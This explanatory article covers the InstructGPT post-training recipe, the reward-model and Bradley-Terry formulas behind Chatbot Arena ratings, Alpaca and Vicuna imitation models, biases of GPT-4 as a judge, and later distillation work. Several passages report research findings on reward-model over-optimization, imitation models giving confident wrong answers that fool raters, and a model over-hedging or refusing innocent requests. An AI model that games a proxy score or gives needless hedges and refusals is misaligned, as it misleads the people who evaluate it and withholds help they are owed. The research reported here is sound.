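# Open-weight models trained on the InstructGPT recipe and how public leaderboards rank them

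## What the InstructGPT recipe is and how models are ranked

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers usually build an assistant such as ChatGPT in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a very large collection of text, which produces a *base model*. In post-training, developers train the base model further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Most post-training today descends from InstructGPT, a method OpenAI published in early 2022. People wrote example answers for the model to imitate and ranked answers the model produced, and OpenAI used the rankings to build the reward for reinforcement learning.

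An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Lambert (2026), in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, distinguishes this from open source, where the developer also publishes the training data and code. Llama (from Meta), Qwen (Alibaba), Kimi (Moonshot AI), GLM (Zhipu) and DeepSeek's models are open-weight families. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, is open source. Claude and the main GPT models are available only through their developers' own services. Models that are free to download can still carry license conditions. Zhipu's license for GLM-5.3 requires a security review above a revenue threshold of $10 billion, while DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT license.

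OpenAI published the InstructGPT method but not the weights, so anyone who wanted to copy the recipe needed a good base model of their own. Lambert starts a timeline of key open-weight models with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, and new ones have followed every few months since. Public leaderboards became the usual way to compare them. A leaderboard may rank models by test scores, another model's judgments or human votes. The value of a high rank depends on the measurement used and how closely it resembles the signal the developer trained on.

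### From text predictor to assistant

A base model continues a text, and to a base model an instruction is one more text to continue. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, give a good example. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion parameters, for a short story in French about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, as if it were filling out a page of writing exercises. The InstructGPT model of the same size wrote about the frog. (The researchers picked the prompt to illustrate the point, though they did not pick among the outputs.)

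Instruction tuning means training a model on instructions paired with good answers. Before OpenAI tried it, other researchers had compiled public academic tasks into two large instruction datasets, FLAN and T0. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each and compared the results with InstructGPT. Their evaluators preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time over the FLAN version and 79% over the T0 version. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to academic datasets favoring tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Any leaderboard that ranks models by automatically graded tests has some of the same mismatch with what users ask for.

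### The three stages

| Stage | What people supplied | Training prompts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Written answers | 12,725 (11,295 from contractors, 1,430 from customers) | A model that imitates the answers |
| Reward model | Rankings of four to nine answers | 33,207 (6,623 from contractors, 26,584 from customers) | A model that scores answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing beyond the prompts | 31,144 (all from customers) | InstructGPT |

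*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom the paper calls labelers, through Upwork and Scale AI to write answers for GPT-3 to learn from. They also wrote most of the prompts, because customers of the original GPT-3 seldom typed plain instructions. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for the contractors' prompts and 88 for the customers'. After one pass through the data, the model was already overfitting, meaning that it got worse at predicting answers it had not seen. People still preferred its output when training continued, so the team ran 16 passes.

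The *reward model* turns comparisons into a number. For each prompt a labeler ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking $K$ answers settles $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which makes 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The team then trained a network to minimize this loss:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

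Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the labeler ranked higher, $y_l$ is the one ranked lower, and $D$ is the set of all such comparisons. The network, with parameters $\theta$, assigns answer $y$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps a prompt with nine answers from outweighing a prompt with four. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

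For example, if the network scores both answers equally, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the pair contributes a loss of 0.69. If it scores the preferred answer two points higher, $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores the preferred answer two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore widens the gap when the network agrees with the labelers, and pushes the scores toward the labelers' order much more strongly when it disagrees. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters throughout because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

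In the last stage the labelers drop out. The SFT model generates an answer to a customer's prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called *proximal policy optimization* (PPO) adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Over the whole run the model produced about 256,000 answers. The full objective, which PPO tries to make as large as possible, has three parts:

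$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \pi_\phi}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(x)\big]$$

The model in training has parameters $\phi$, and $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The first average is over customers' prompts and the answers that this model currently produces. $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the SFT model, which is kept frozen. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model in training becomes more likely to give answers that the SFT model would rarely have given. The coefficient $\beta$, which OpenAI set to 0.02, sets the size of the penalty. An answer that is a hundred times more likely than under the SFT model has its reward lowered by 0.02 × log 100, or about 0.09 points.

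The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the labelers' preferences. It was trained mostly on comparisons involving answers from SFT models, so its scores are least reliable for answers unlike those. Without the penalty, training can produce text that scores well but that people would dislike. Ouyang and colleagues call this over-optimization of the reward model. The same risk applies to any score that developers can train against, including a leaderboard ranking.

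Without the term with $\gamma$, training on customers' prompts lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The paper calls this drop an "alignment tax". The term trains the model to keep predicting text from $D_{\text{pretrain}}$, the data GPT-3 originally learned from, and $\gamma$ (27.8) sets how much weight this gets. Adding this text reversed most of the drop, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests, SQuAD and DROP. Raising $\beta$ instead lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores.

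These stages took far less computation than pretraining. For the largest model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) and PPO took 60, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI's public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), says the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since training with less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining could not teach much that was new. Once someone releases the weights of a base model, a university group can manage the remaining few percent of the computation, but the human data is harder to get. Later developers reduced these requirements further. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preference data without a separate reward model, and verifiable rewards replace the learned score with an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

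### What the training changed

In the paper's headline comparison, labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Labelers chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model over GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time (±4 points) when GPT-3 got a *few-shot* prompt, which includes worked examples to get it to follow instructions.

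The same paper has other results that do not match these preference results as neatly. The clearest improvement was that InstructGPT models invented facts less often than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only information from the supplied text, they made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

InstructGPT's results were weaker on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but their results section describes the improvements as "small but significant" and notes that the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. People had preferred that 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a model a hundred times larger. One test on one small model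 is limited evidence, but it shows that people can come to prefer a model's answers much more without those answers becoming more truthful.

Toxicity depended on the prompt. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. This advantage disappeared without the instruction, and InstructGPT was far more toxic than GPT-3 when instructed to be offensive. It showed no improvement on two tests of social bias. The toxicity results are what one would expect from a model that had learned to follow instructions. During training, the labelers put helpfulness to the user first. OpenAI asked them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only for the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues describe this tendency to follow instructions as perhaps their models' greatest limitation. They left refusals to later work and warned that a model trained to refuse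 might also refuse innocent requests.

Some of the remaining faults probably came from the labelers' instructions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the large InstructGPT model answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed several factors. The researchers had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain matters, and they suspect that labelers therefore ranked hedged answers higher and the reward model learned to favor them.

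### Whose preferences

Ouyang and colleagues openly acknowledge that the "human feedback" used to train InstructGPT reflects the influence of several particular groups, not people in general. Paid labelers supplied the answers and rankings. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts for the later stages. For most of the project, those customers came off a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees.

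The labelers were mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American, and about three quarters were under 35. More than 96% of the training data was in English. OpenAI chose the labelers with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well their judgments agreed with the researchers'. The paper therefore claims only that the method can align a model to a particular reference group for a particular application, and does not argue that this group was the right one.

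Two training labelers chose the same answer only about 73% of the time. A second set of labelers, who had taken no screening test and produced no training data, agreed with each other 77% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first set. The team also split its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the new group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labelers they had learned from. A reward model thus predicted a new labeler's choice nearly as well as another labeler would have. This suggests that the models did not overfit much to individual labelers, but it is weaker evidence about people unlike these contractors. The rate of disagreement also means that roughly one comparison in four could have gone the other way with a different labeler, and most comparisons had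 only one labeler because of cost.

### Three kinds of leaderboard

Once many developers were using versions of this recipe, people needed a way to compare the resulting models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) classifies evaluation methods by whether the prompts are fixed or fresh and whether scoring uses known correct answers or preferences. Three combinations have mattered most for open-weight models.

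Test scores come from fixed questions with known answers. The classic example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Such tests are inexpensive, and anyone can repeat them. But most people's requests are more open-ended than the test questions. The questions also tend to leak into training data, a problem known as contamination, so a model can score well because it was trained on them.

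A *model judge* is a strong language model, in the early years usually GPT-4, that grades an answer to an open-ended prompt or chooses between two answers. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval use this method. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) recommends it as a scalable way to approximate human preferences, which are very costly to collect. The quality of the approximation depends on whether the judge's choices match people's and whether it has biases of its own.

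Chatbot comparisons and knowledge tests can rank the same models differently. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), an overview for engineers, cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on 9,000 conversation samples led to better results in chatbot comparisons than fine-tuning on 450,000 samples of public instruction data. In that experiment, models with higher chatbot scores did not consistently score higher on knowledge tests.

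The remaining method is to collect human votes, and the best-known project that does this is Chatbot Arena, which the research organization LMSYS opened in the spring of 2023. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor may continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote cast with the names showing does not count towards the official ranking.

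By January 2024 Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, with 77% of conversations in English. It now has more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users, far more people than the 40 contractors OpenAI used. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, which fixes one weakness of the InstructGPT data, where labelers had to guess what the customer behind a prompt had wanted. But the voters choose themselves, and nobody trains them or gives them a rubric about truth and harm. Chiang and colleagues chose side-by-side voting because a common grading standard seemed unworkable across so many strangers. A voter who asks about something unfamiliar may be unable to tell which answer is correct. Arena's answers up to January 2024 averaged 269 tokens, several times the length of what OpenAI's labelers had written, and in answers that long, style can easily sway a vote.

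### One formula for training and ranking

Ranking models by their raw win rates in pairwise votes can be misleading, because one model may have faced mostly weak opponents and another mostly strong ones. The standard remedy is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model's loss uses the same formula.

Give every competitor $i$ a positive strength $u_i$, and suppose that its chance of beating $j$ is its share of their combined strength:

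$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{u_i}{u_i + u_j}$$

A competitor three times as strong as its rival wins three times in four. Now write each strength as $u_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ can be any number, positive or negative, and divide top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

That is the Bradley-Terry formula. The chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores, passed through the same logistic function as before. To find the scores from a set of votes, choose those that make the observed votes as probable as possible. Multiplying the probabilities of all the votes and taking the negative logarithm turns this into minimizing a sum:

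$$-\sum_{\text{votes}} \log \sigma\big(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}}\big)$$

Apart from the averaging, this is the InstructGPT reward-model loss. In training, a network computes a score $r_\theta(x,y)$ for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, so it can score answers that no person has ever compared. The leaderboard instead gives each model a single score that covers all its answers to all prompts.

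*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also distinguishes between estimating the strength of known players and predicting results for new ones. Ranking chatbots is close to the Bradley-Terry formula's original use, which the paper compares to ranking sports teams, because a few dozen players meet thousands of times. Treating each prompt-answer pair as a player is further from that use, because each pair appears in only a handful of matches, usually with one judge.

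In both uses, the formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. OpenAI had to set a zero point for its reward model, and used the average score of the labelers' written answers. Chiang and colleagues fix one model's score at zero and measure the others from there. An Arena score therefore doesn't show whether a model is good or safe in any absolute sense. If every model became less truthful in a way that voters didn't notice, the leaderboard would not change.

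Arena originally used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Elo updates a player's rating after every game, so recent games weigh more, which suits players whose skill changes. In a December 2023 blog post, *Chatbot Arena*, LMSYS explained that it was switching to a Bradley-Terry fit over the whole history of votes because most models do not change after release and the organizers have all the results in one place. The new method also gave more stable ratings and better estimates of their uncertainty. A tie counts as half a win for each side. Because Arena deliberately shows some pairs more often than others, the fit weights each vote to cancel the imbalance.

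The look of Elo survived the change. Arena stretches the scores by a factor of 400 and adds 1,000, which Arena itself describes as "purely cosmetic". The version of the calculation that *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reprints uses powers of 10 where the formula above uses powers of $e$, so for two ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

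For a gap of 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and $10^{-0.25}$ is 0.562. One divided by 1.562 is 0.64, so the higher-rated model should win about 64% of votes. (Using $e$ instead of 10 would wrongly give 56%.) In December 2023, GPT-4-Turbo was rated 1217 and Claude 2.1 was rated 1118, a gap of 99 points, so Claude should still have won more than a third of the votes between them. A 10-point gap corresponds to a 51.4% win rate, and a 200-point gap to 76%. Conversely, the 85% preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 corresponds to a gap of about 300 points.

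Small gaps in score deserve little attention even when there are enough votes to confirm them, and often there are not. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its published ranking code, includes a sample table of models from 2025. OpenAI's o3 is fourth with 1079 points, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1-0528 is seventh with 1074. Their 95% confidence intervals (1073 to 1086 and 1067 to 1082) overlap for well over half their width, and the gap between their scores corresponds to a predicted split of about 50.7 to 49.3 in head-to-head votes.

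Arena can also add a term to the formula for anything besides the models' identity that might affect a vote, estimate its effect from the data and remove it. This corrects only for influences that someone has thought to measure. Style control corrects for length and formatting. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles, and found that these voters favored the answer on the left. They also favored models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias.

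Since July 30, 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, a product called AutoEval has combined the two uses of the formula. AutoEval is a reward model that Arena trained on millions of its users' votes. When a new model comes out, AutoEval scores its answers and those of other models, converts each difference in score into a probability, and feeds the results into the usual ranking as though they were votes. This produces a provisional rank in under an hour, which human votes later update. Arena tested the system on models released after its training data ended in April 2026 and found a correlation above 0.98 between the AutoEval ranking and the human one. AutoEval also predicted individual votes 8–10% more accurately than leading language models acting as judges.

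These are strong results for a substitute for human voters, but the tested models presumably came out before any developer could optimize for an AutoEval score. OpenAI added a drift penalty to its training objective because a reward model stops tracking people's preferences once a model is optimized hard against it, and a leaderboard has no such penalty.

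## Alpaca and Vicuna, trained on OpenAI models' answers and judged by GPT-4

LLaMA gave university groups a base model, but they had no money for contractors to write and rank answers. By the end of March 2023, two groups had worked around this in nearly the same way, by training LLaMA to imitate answers that OpenAI's models had written. They used only the first of the InstructGPT recipe's three stages, supervised fine-tuning.

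### Two cheap copies

Alpaca, from Stanford, came first. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project, Self-Instruct. They showed examples from this set to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and had it generate 52,000 more instructions with answers for less than $500, or about a cent each. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

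OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists text-davinci-003 under "InstructGPT models". According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained it with a reward model and PPO. So although the Stanford team skipped the recipe's last two stages, it trained Alpaca on answers from a model that had been through them, and Alpaca got the labelers' preferences indirectly through those answers.

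Five of Alpaca's authors, all students, compared its answers blind with those of text-davinci-003. Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. With 179 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with a modest advantage for either model. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test on new prompts, because OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024. Taori and colleagues also reported that Alpaca gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974, and they thought Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003 did.

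LMSYS, a group of students and faculty at Berkeley and several other universities, built the second model, Vicuna. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team gathered about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. The team filtered out poor or inappropriate conversations, then trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on the rest in a day, for about $300. The conversations contained real users' questions, often with follow-ups, whereas Alpaca had learned only from single exchanges.

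Taori and colleagues limited Alpaca to academic research because LLaMA's license ruled out commercial use, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models to develop competitors, and they had not designed adequate safety measures. They published the data and the training recipe, and asked Meta for guidance about releasing the weights. Stanford later took down its public Alpaca demo, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". LMSYS released Vicuna's weights for non-commercial use but kept the training conversations private.

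### What "90% of ChatGPT's quality" meant

LMSYS announced that Vicuna had more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. In a footnote, LMSYS described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific", but people repeated the figure much more widely than the caveat.

GPT-4 wrote questions in eight categories, including role-play, coding and Fermi problems (rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up), and the team selected ten per category. For each of the 80 questions, GPT-4 then compared Vicuna's answer with one rival's and gave each a score out of 10, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Vicuna's scores totaled 638, which is 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

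| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total | Lower total as a share of the higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 74% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 83% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The Alpaca row shows that such a percentage means little. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to Alpaca on more than 90% of the questions, yet Alpaca's total was still 83% of Vicuna's. GPT-4 seldom gave very low scores, so even a model that lost nearly every comparison looked fairly close. Vicuna matched or beat ChatGPT on 45% of the questions and lost on the rest. Vicuna's total ranged from 638 to 704 depending on the rival, although GPT-4 was presumably grading the same 80 answers each time. The scores depended on the other answer in the prompt, but dividing one total by another treats them as absolute.

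Within weeks, human votes provided a rough check on GPT-4's judgments. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) gave GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, a rating of 1155 and Vicuna-13B a rating of 1083. Under the rating formula, that 72-point gap means Vicuna should win about 40% of votes between the two. This was an impressive result for a $300 training run, and it made Vicuna the highest-ranked open-weight model on the board. Alpaca-13B was 179 points behind Vicuna, so it should win about 26% of votes against it. GPT-4 had preferred Alpaca's answer to Vicuna's less than 10% of the time. The comparison is loose because the questions differed, but GPT-4 seems to have ranked these models in the right order while exaggerating the gap between Vicuna and Alpaca.

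### GPT-4 as a substitute for human judges

The Vicuna team then tested the method properly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 human-written questions, each with a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A.

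To see whether GPT-4's choices matched people's, the team had 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 and a human judge agreed 85% of the time on the first question, while two humans agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

The 85% slightly overstates GPT-4's agreement with people because it excludes ties. The team asked GPT-4 about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted contradictory verdicts as ties, so the figure leaves out the cases where GPT-4 contradicted itself. Only 859 of 1,343 votes remained. The 81% agreement between people, in turn, somewhat understates how well a judge could do. If two people out of three choose answer A and the third chooses B, only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, but a judge that picks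 A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues therefore calculated how often an individual's vote matched the majority's, which is the best any judge could do. That rate was 90%, five points higher than GPT-4's.

GPT-4's agreement with human judges also depended on how far apart the two models were in quality. It approached 100% when one was much better and dropped to about 70% when they were close. GPT-4 was therefore a weaker guide to human opinion on close pairs, where a leaderboard is more useful than it is for telling GPT-4 from base LLaMA.

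One problem was *position bias*, a tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then asked several judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of the questions and chose whichever answer came first on 30%. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, chose the first answer on 75%. Similar answers make this a hard test, and the bias nearly vanished when GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with base LLaMA. Between GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, essentially the match behind the 90% claim, GPT-4 was consistent on only 74% of the questions. A simple remedy is to ask in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree, though this doubles the number of comparisons. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes position bias as one of the most extensively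 studied faults of model judges.

GPT-4 was much more consistent on math than on writing, but it could be consistently wrong. In 20 trials with math problems, it accepted an incorrect answer 14 times. One problem was to count the integers that satisfy $|x+5|<10$. GPT-4 found the correct answer, 19, when it worked alone. As a judge, it copied an assistant's arithmetic error and answered 20, even though it had been told to solve the problem first. The failures fell from 14 to 3 when GPT-4 solved each problem separately and was then shown its solution as a reference while grading.

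Whether judges favor their own answers was harder to establish. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Zheng and colleagues thought they had too little data to call this self-preference. A model may also rate its own answers highly because they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments of their quality and counts only the difference as bias. On Arena Hard, a public set of test prompts, *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference ranging from −38% to +90% across judges, so some models underrate themselves.

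The bias can extend to a judge's relatives. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favor models from their own family, and even models that merely behave similarly. This matters for Vicuna, which had learned to write from ChatGPT and then faced a judge from the same company. If GPT-4 liked the house style, that would have helped Vicuna against Bard. It would have helped much less against ChatGPT, which wrote in the same style. (GPT-4 also had some weakness for long answers, which AlpacaEval's developers later tried to correct for.)

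GPT-4 graded MT-Bench answers one at a time, out of 10. A version of Vicuna-13B trained on more conversations averaged 6.39, and GPT-3.5 averaged 7.94. Dividing Vicuna's score by GPT-3.5's, as LMSYS had done in March, gives 80%, so LMSYS's headline percentage depended heavily on the questions. Vicuna's average win rate was close to GPT-3.5's on science questions (47% against 53%) but far lower on math (18% against 64%).

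Another result from the same paper is more worrying for anyone who relies on a model judge, because GPT-4 graded two models almost equally even though their scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, were nearly ten points apart. Zheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different amounts of ShareGPT data. Just 3,000 selected conversations raised its MT-Bench score, which GPT-4 assigns, from 2.74 to 5.95, and the full dataset, with about 75 times as much text, raised it to 6.00. The small set raised the MMLU score only from 35.2 to 37.3, while the full set raised it to 47.1.

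### Style without the knowledge

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley examined this gap between manner and knowledge in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) to imitate ChatGPT. Their broad dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They varied the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens to see whether more imitation data brought a model closer to ChatGPT.

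The imitations looked excellent to human raters. The team hired 71 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to compare answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written which. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers write that the quality initially surprised them.

Automatic tests gave a very different result. On MMLU, HumanEval (programming problems) and Natural Questions (short factual questions), models trained on the broad dataset did no better than the base models, and sometimes did worse. The team also made a narrow dataset by having ChatGPT write 6,000 question-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT got 31.

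| Base model | No imitation | Broad ChatGPT data | Narrow data for this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

For the larger model, the 11-point gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT shrank by 7 points with the narrow data and grew by 5 with the broad data. Imitation could improve a particular skill when the examples covered it, but at this scale it could not carry over ChatGPT's abilities in general. Moving to a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data.

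Zheng and colleagues found that training on a lot of ShareGPT data raised MMLU scores, but Gudibande and colleagues found that it didn't. Zheng's team trained on up to 370 million tokens for three epochs, while Gudibande's trained on at most 150 million for one. That may explain the difference, but neither paper tests it. The claim that broad imitation adds no knowledge is therefore less secure than the claim that it adds far less than the ratings suggest.

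Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the imitations matched ChatGPT's style, which helps explain why the raters missed this. When ChatGPT answered with a list, base LLaMA also did so 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. One prompt asked how actor-critic methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, improve on an older algorithm called REINFORCE. Both models gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation's was wrong throughout. A crowd worker with little time and no knowledge of the subject has no easy way to tell two such confident, well-organized answers apart.

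The choice of prompts probably made an imitation's errors even harder to detect. The team had removed coding prompts because crowd workers could not review them reliably, but errors in code are among the easiest to expose, since the program fails.

Replacing the workers with GPT-4 did not solve the problem, because its ratings followed the same trends, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. The 85% agreement in Zheng's study may therefore partly reflect errors that GPT-4 and people share, and agreement of that kind doesn't make a ranking more accurate.

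Gudibande and colleagues, like OpenAI, think a model gets its abilities mainly from pretraining, and they explain the missing knowledge this way. Their imitation data was roughly a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data. They also warn that fine-tuning on answers that depend on facts the base model never learned may train it to guess confidently when it gets similar questions.

The imitation models also copied some useful behavior from ChatGPT. As training data increased, their outputs became less toxic because they had learned to decline questionable requests. Neither the Vicuna post nor the MT-Bench paper measured anything like this, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their work "largely neglects safety".

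### When imitation began to work

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should build better base models instead of copying closed ones. They noted that they had tried only supervised training with fairly simple ways of collecting data. *Basic Reading Distillation* (2025) credits Mukherjee and colleagues with answering the criticism later in 2023, by training on explanations as well as answers and covering more tasks.

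The strongest reply came from *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), once better base models were available. It used the same single training stage as Alpaca and Vicuna, supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers. But it started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a far more capable model than the LLaMA of similar size, and its training examples contained long step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how models trained on four successive datasets scored on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

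| Model | Training examples | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 12.7% | 31.8% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 25.3% | 44.1% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 38.7% | 47.0% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 53.3% | 53.7% |

These tests have known answers, so a confident tone doesn't raise a model's score. In the last step, the AIME score rose by almost 15 points even though the dataset barely grew. Guha and colleagues had run more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose the data. They got better results when they drew questions from a few good sources instead of mixing many, and when they collected several answers to each question. Answers from QwQ-32B also made better training data than answers from DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scores higher on the same tests.

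This overturns the 2023 pessimism about imitation as a method, but the finding that a model improves mainly at what its examples cover still holds. OpenThinker3 trained on math, code and science, and improved at those. It scored 10.2% on a multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. An earlier model that DeepSeek had trained in a similar way scored 12.4%, though it trailed OpenThinker3 by 15 points on AIME.

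Developers call training on another model's outputs *distillation*. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes using data from closed models to train smaller open-weight ones as common practice. Gudibande and colleagues had thought imitation only a moderate concern for companies, but by 2026 governments were arguing about it. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that US agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation in September, and that China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and the technique neutral. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) reported in November that the practice could weaken US limits on chip sales, since Chinese developers can use their American rivals' models to build abilities in their own.

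## The Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by test scores

Gudibande and colleagues needed tests with known answers to see how little their imitation models had learned from ChatGPT. From 2023 until March 2025, Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open-weight models and datasets, ran tests of that kind on thousands of models and published the results as the Open LLM Leaderboard.

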